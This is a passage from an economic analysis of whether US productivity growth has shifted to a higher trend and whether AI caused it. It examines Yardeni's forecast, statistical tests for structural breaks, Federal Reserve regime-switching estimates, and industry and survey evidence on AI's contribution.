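The required growth rates were almost the same using the September 2026 data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Productivity would have to grow about 3.4 percent a year from mid-2026 for an average of 3 percent, and 4.8 percent a year for an average of 4 percent. If the revision due on December 8 raises third-quarter productivity growth to about 4.5 percent, as the stronger GDP estimate suggests, the required rates will fall by less than 0.1 percentage point.

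An average of 3 percent is ambitious but possible. Productivity grew 3.2 percent in 2024, so the economy would have to do slightly better than that for more than three years in a row. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that productivity in a slightly narrower sector grew about 3.0 percent a year from 1996 to 1999, during the computer and internet boom.

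An average of 4 percent is much less likely. Productivity would have to grow 4.9 percent a year, faster than the peaks Yardeni wants to match. If hours kept growing at 0.4 percent a year, as they have since 2019, nonfarm output would have to grow by more than 5 percent a year until the end of the decade.

### From past cycles to a forecast

Yardeni's chart covers more than 70 years but few cycles. One full cycle runs between the highs of the mid-1960s and early 2000s, and another, which overlaps it, runs between the lows of the early 1980s and mid-2010s. The quarterly series begins in 1947, so it contains only 15 separate five-year periods and excludes the 1920s, the decade that gave the forecast its name.

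Some of the wave pattern comes from the averaging. Each reading shares 19 of its 20 quarters with the one before, so a single unusually strong quarter raises the average for five years. Such averages produce long, smooth swings even from random data, an effect named after the economist Eugen Slutsky. The slowdown of the 1970s and the revival of the 1990s were real changes, but the smooth line makes the next turn look more predictable than it is.

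Past cycles don't suggest a peak by 2030 either. The last climb, from the early 1980s to the early 2000s, took about 20 years. A climb of the same length from the end of 2015 would peak in the mid-2030s. But we have no good reason to expect the same length, because the causes differ each time. The 1990s revival owed much to computers, while Yardeni's list of technologies for this decade ranges from biotechnology to batteries.

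Turning points are also hard to recognize as they happen. When Yardeni wrote in 2021 that productivity growth had been speeding up since 2015, the latest data were for the first quarter of 2021. The pandemic had just raised measured productivity, and much of that gain had disappeared by mid-2022.

Yardeni's best argument is that labor shortages and several maturing technologies favor faster growth now, much as electricity, cars and the assembly line did in the 1920s. This argument doesn't depend on cycles repeating. He wrote in October 2026 that the idea had sounded "a bit delusional" when he first proposed it and had "played out very well so far". Productivity growth has risen from its pace in the 2010s, but only to its long-run average.

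The 1990s offer him better support, because they show how late the five-year average can be. These are the averages for five-year periods in the annual FRED data:

| Five years to | Average growth |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.6% |
| 1996 | 1.7% |
| 1997 | 1.2% |
| 1998 | 1.8% |
| 1999 | about 2.5% |

The average fell to its lowest point in 1997, when the revival was already under way. Productivity grew a respectable 1.9 percent that year, but the average dropped because the 4.4 percent growth of 1992 was no longer included. By 1999 the average had doubled, partly because two very weak years, 1993 and 1994, had dropped out. Someone relying on this measure in 1997 would have missed the boom, so today's average of 1.9 percent cannot rule one out.

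## Whether the figures show a lasting break and whether AI caused it

Productivity has grown about 2.7 percent a year since the start of 2023, compared with 1.5 percent a year in the business cycle before the pandemic. If that gain of 1.2 percentage points lasted, it would be a large *structural break*, which is a lasting change in the average growth rate of a series. Whether the gain will last and whether AI caused it are separate questions, because a lasting break could have other causes and AI could raise productivity growth for only a few years.

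### Why a recent break is hard to detect

The seven annualized quarterly rates since the start of 2025 range from −0.9 to 5.2 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. The period since the start of 2023 contains 15 quarters and the previous cycle contains 48. If every quarter varies that much, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

2.1 × √(1/15 + 1/48) ≈ 0.6 percentage points.

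The gain of 1.2 points is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 2 that economists usually want before they rule out chance. Even 1.9 is generous, because quarterly growth varied fairly little over the last seven quarters. In the year from mid-2021 to mid-2022, quarterly rates ranged from −5.9 to 6.3 percent. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the gain would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

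The choice of starting date also makes the evidence for a break look stronger. People measure from 2023 because growth picked up then, and anyone who looks for the best starting date in a noisy series will find an apparent acceleration somewhere. The standard test for a break at an unknown date, which the econometrician Donald Andrews developed in the 1990s, corrects for this. It compares the averages before and after every possible date and takes the largest difference relative to its standard error. Because it checks so many dates, that difference must be about 3 standard errors, rather than the usual 2, to be statistically significant.

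This test cannot yet be used to check for a break in 2023. A break near either end of the sample would leave one of the two averages based on only a few quarters, so the usual version excludes break dates in the first and last 15 percent of the sample. The series has 318 quarterly growth rates from the second quarter of 1947 to the third quarter of 2026, and 15 percent of that is about 48 quarters, or 12 years. The latest break the test can find is therefore in 2014, and a break at the start of 2023 would not be testable until about 2036. An economist could test for a 2023 break now by starting the sample in 2005, but that would leave out the earlier shifts that show what a real break looks like.

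Forecasters have been slow to recognize past breaks too. Williams (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls this the "recognition problem" in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*. His main example is the slowdown of the early 1970s. The White House Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of trend growth only gradually for most of that decade, then cut it sharply in 1979. Economists now date the slowdown after the internet boom to about 2005, but in April 2007 Fernald, Thipphavong and Trehan were still asking, in *Will fast productivity growth persist?*, whether fast growth would continue.

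### The San Francisco Fed's model

Another approach is to estimate how likely it is that growth has already shifted. Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster do this in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), published in May. They use a *regime-switching model*, which assumes that the economy is always in either a high-growth or a low-growth state. The calculation runs as follows:

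1. Growth in any quarter equals the average for the current state plus random noise. Nobody can observe the state directly.
2. The state usually carries over to the next quarter, with a small chance of a switch.
3. Each new growth figure changes the probability of the high-growth state. The probability rises if the figure is more typical of high growth and falls if it is more typical of low growth.
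4. The economists then re-estimate the probability for every past quarter using the whole sample, so later data can change the verdict on earlier years.

An example with invented numbers shows how slowly the probability moves. Suppose growth averages 3.0 percent in the high state and 1.5 percent in the low state, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points in both, and the high state starts with a probability of 30 percent. Productivity then grows 3.6 percent in a quarter. With normally distributed noise, that figure is

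exp{[(3.6 − 1.5)² − (3.6 − 3.0)²] ÷ (2 × 2.5²)} ≈ 1.38

times as likely in the high state as in the low one. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.59, which is a probability of 37 percent. If growth in the next quarter is 0.8 percent, the probability falls back to about 30 percent. Ignoring the small chance of a switch, it would take ten quarters in a row at 3.6 percent to push the probability above 90 percent.

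With actual data to the end of 2025, Abdelrahman and Foerster put the probability of the high-growth state at about 57 percent using labor productivity and 21 percent using total factor productivity (TFP). They conclude that neither figure is high enough to show that a high-growth period has begun. The labor productivity figure is still a clear change from August 2020, when Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman estimated in *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* that the United States had been in the low-growth state since 2004.

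To see what the model would have shown early in the 1990s boom, the two economists reran it with data ending in 1997. Both probabilities were rising in 1996 and 1997, but neither was conclusive. Labor productivity gave the more optimistic reading. Uncertainty at the time was greater than these results suggest, because the rerun used today's revised figures rather than those available then.

Weak signals are therefore compatible with the early years of a boom, but they are not evidence that one is under way, because the 1990s are a single case that the economists chose knowing how it ended. To interpret today's readings, we also need to know how often similar readings were not followed by a boom. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) reports several such false alarms, mostly around major turning points such as the recession of 2007 to 2009.

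### Other estimates of the odds

The Cleveland article uses a model by economists James Kahn and Robert Rich, which estimates that productivity growth averages 1.3 percent in a low-growth state and 3.0 percent in a high-growth state. The model also uses data on real pay and consumption, which tend to follow productivity in the long run. When tested on the data available at the time, it detected the shifts of 1997 and 2005 within about two years.

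In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, Musalem (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports a newer estimate that the bank's staff produced using the Kahn and Rich approach.

| Estimate | Based on | Data through | Probability of high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Fed | Labor productivity, real pay, consumption | 2024 Q3 | 41% |
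| San Francisco Fed | Labor productivity | 2025 Q4 | 57% |
| San Francisco Fed | TFP | 2025 Q4 | 21% |
| Musalem | Kahn and Rich approach | 2026 Q1 | 25% |

Slow growth in real pay may help explain why the St. Louis estimate is so much lower than the San Francisco one for labor productivity. Pay has lagged behind productivity as labor's share of output has fallen, and that lag lowers the estimate from a model based on the assumption that the two move together.

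All four estimates predate the latest data. Productivity growth averaged about 2.9 percent in the second and third quarters of 2026, close to the Kahn and Rich model's high-growth average, so new estimates would probably be somewhat higher. Two more quarters of data are still unlikely to establish whether the break is lasting.

*What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) cites an early 2026 analysis by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who found that productivity was 2.2 percent above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, before the pandemic. Spread over six years, that is less than 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. This does not show that growth has moved to a permanently higher rate.

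### The gap between labor productivity and TFP

Labor productivity has grown faster than total factor productivity (TFP) since 2022, which means much of the gain comes from capital deepening (more capital per hour worked). Abdelrahman and Foerster interpret this to mean that workers have better tools, but broader gains in efficiency have not yet appeared. They found a similar gap starting in mid-1996, early in the computer boom.

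Capital per hour can rise without a surge in investment if hours grow more slowly. Growth in hours worked fell by about 4.1 percentage points between 2022 and 2024. If capital earns 40 percent of income and grew at the same rate in both years, the slowdown in hours alone, without new technology, would have raised labor productivity growth by about 1.6 percentage points (0.4 × 4.1), more than a third of the total improvement between those years.

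AI investment also counts as capital deepening, so modest TFP growth does not rule out that AI raised productivity. If newly installed servers do little useful work at first, capital rises faster than output and measured TFP falls.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, says total factor productivity (TFP) did not drive the labor productivity growth of 2024 and 2025, and he calculated that TFP was falling in 2026 (interviewed in Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). He made that calculation in July, before the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its second-quarter productivity estimate and reported a strong third quarter, so newer data may not show the decline.

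Where the gains come from also affects how long they might last. Musalem argues that a recovery driven by automation and capital deepening is less likely to persist. Firms have to keep adding equipment to sustain that kind of growth, and each addition tends to bring a smaller gain than the last.

### Output from building data centers

AI can raise measured productivity when companies build data centers and when people use AI to work more efficiently. Yardeni's recent evidence is mostly about building data centers. In September 2026, *Dell Results Suggest AI Productivity Boom Is Here* (Yardeni, 2026) cited quarterly results showing that Dell's revenue had risen 58 percent in a year and its revenue from AI servers had doubled. Yardeni took the demand for computing as a sign that AI adoption was accelerating. He added that rapid output growth with little growth in labor input was already a clear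 sign of higher productivity.

Yardeni was largely right about GDP growth in the quarter. The GDPNow model he cited put it at 4.8 percent, not far above the latest official estimate. But Dell's results don't show why growth was strong. Dell's revenue is money its customers spent, and those customers become more productive only if the servers help them produce more than they otherwise would.

The chip maker Nvidia's results are slightly better evidence of adoption. In *AI Buildout Is Stimulating The Economy* (August 2026), Yardeni noted that its revenue from the largest cloud companies had risen 102 percent in a year, while its revenue from other customers had risen 138 percent. More kinds of companies are buying AI hardware, but their purchases show only what they expect from it. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, treat the spending as a bet on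 a future boom. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the two economists argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

The AI buildout itself has added little to output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, simulated the boom with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. Spending on data centers and their equipment began to exceed its earlier trend in mid-2024, and by the third quarter of 2026 the excess had reached 1.3 percent of GDP. About three quarters of that excess went on imports, which add nothing to GDP. Furman estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the extra spending by people whose AI stocks rose in value.

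Even if all of the 0.3 percent came from nonfarm businesses and required no extra hours, it would raise their productivity by only about 0.4 percent in total, while productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was 5.3 percent above its 2024 average. On this estimate, construction is a poor explanation for most of the recent growth, though the estimate comes from a single model and leaves out any productivity benefits from the new equipment. Construction also cannot explain the start of the upturn, because productivity had been recovering for more than a year before the extra spending began.

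### Efficiency from using AI

Timing is also a problem for the view that AI use caused the upturn. Productivity growth picked up in 2023, when ChatGPT was only months old and few companies had built generative AI into their work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper published in November, concludes that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. It finds that AI has had only small effects on aggregate productivity so far, and notes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Most of the analysis dates from June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter.

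Other explanations fit 2023 better. The Cleveland article points to the end of pandemic supply disruptions, which would bring a one-time gain. Musalem gives more weight to several years of investment in automation, as firms responded to rising labor and other costs. His explanation is close to Yardeni's argument about labor shortages.

AI could still have raised productivity later, and some economists think the national figures already show it. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued in February 2026 that a productivity liftoff had begun, according to *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), which reports a doubling in 2025. Imas, an economist who had seen no effect in the aggregate data, changed his mind in March after a large upward revision.

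Later revisions have weakened that evidence. Furman's analysis, which Imas cites, used a 2025 growth rate of 2.8 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since cut that rate to 2.4 percent. Neither figure is double the pace of the previous cycle.

Industry data give the optimists better support. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that output per worker in that sector rose 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. It employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so the sector accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. The extra 6 points of growth would add about 0.4 points to national growth in output per worker. This estimate is probably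 high, because it uses older prices and many technology services have since become relatively cheaper.

Stephen Brown of Capital Economics reached a similar view from data for the third quarter of 2025, when output in information and communication technology rose while employment fell. He told clients that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth", according to Fortune (2026). But these industries sell AI as well as use it. A data center needs few staff, so renting out more computing power raises output per worker even if no customer becomes more efficient.

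Gains outside the technology industry would be stronger evidence of an AI-driven boom. *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued in July 2026 that AI's benefits were visible only at technology companies. Between early 2023 and early 2026, profit margins at the seven largest technology companies rose from about 15 to 25 percent, while margins at the rest of the S&P 500 stayed near 10 percent. Slok expects gains elsewhere to take time because of regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing processes.

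Margins are an indirect measure of productivity, though. If all the companies in an industry become more efficient, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers, so their margins may not rise. Slok's figures are good evidence that most companies have not yet profited from AI, but weaker evidence that it has not made their workers more productive.

Studies of individual tasks often find large gains. In research that Imas reviews, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour, and software developers at three companies completed 26 percent more code changes. Another study found that AI made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, although they believed it had sped them up. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30 percent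 in two particular uses but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy.

A gain on one task becomes small when spread across the economy. If a task takes up 5 percent of all working hours and AI lets people finish it in 20 percent less time, it saves 1 percent of all hours. That saving raises output only if people use the freed time productively.

Surveys of companies suggest effects of about this size. Salomé Baslandze and colleagues, whose work Imas also summarizes, surveyed nearly 750 executives. The answers implied that AI raised labor productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services, and by about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives believed the gains were considerably larger than their revenue figures implied, which is a reason for some caution about their expectation that the effects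 would roughly double in 2026.

Furman gave a similar estimate, telling Feng in July that AI had added perhaps 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity is now about 5 percent higher than it would be if the previous cycle's pace had continued, so by his estimate AI accounts for about a tenth of the difference. In November he still called the signs of AI in productivity "debatable and not large".

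Optimists often explain the small effect with the *productivity J-curve*, an idea that Brynjolfsson and two colleagues developed. Companies that adopt a major new technology first spend time on training and reorganization, which official statistics mostly don't count as output. Measured productivity dips, then rises once the new methods work. Furman thinks companies are at different points on this curve. In his view, some have lost productivity while they experiment, most have barely started, and perhaps 10 percent have made large gains.

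The J-curve is a good reason to expect more from AI later, but it does not support the claim that AI caused the upturn. If most adopters are still in the dip, AI has been holding measured productivity down, and something else must have raised it. Furman's preferred forecast is that productivity growth will rise, with help from AI, from about 1.5 percent a year to 2.5 percent, which is still below the 3 to 4 percent that Yardeni has forecast.
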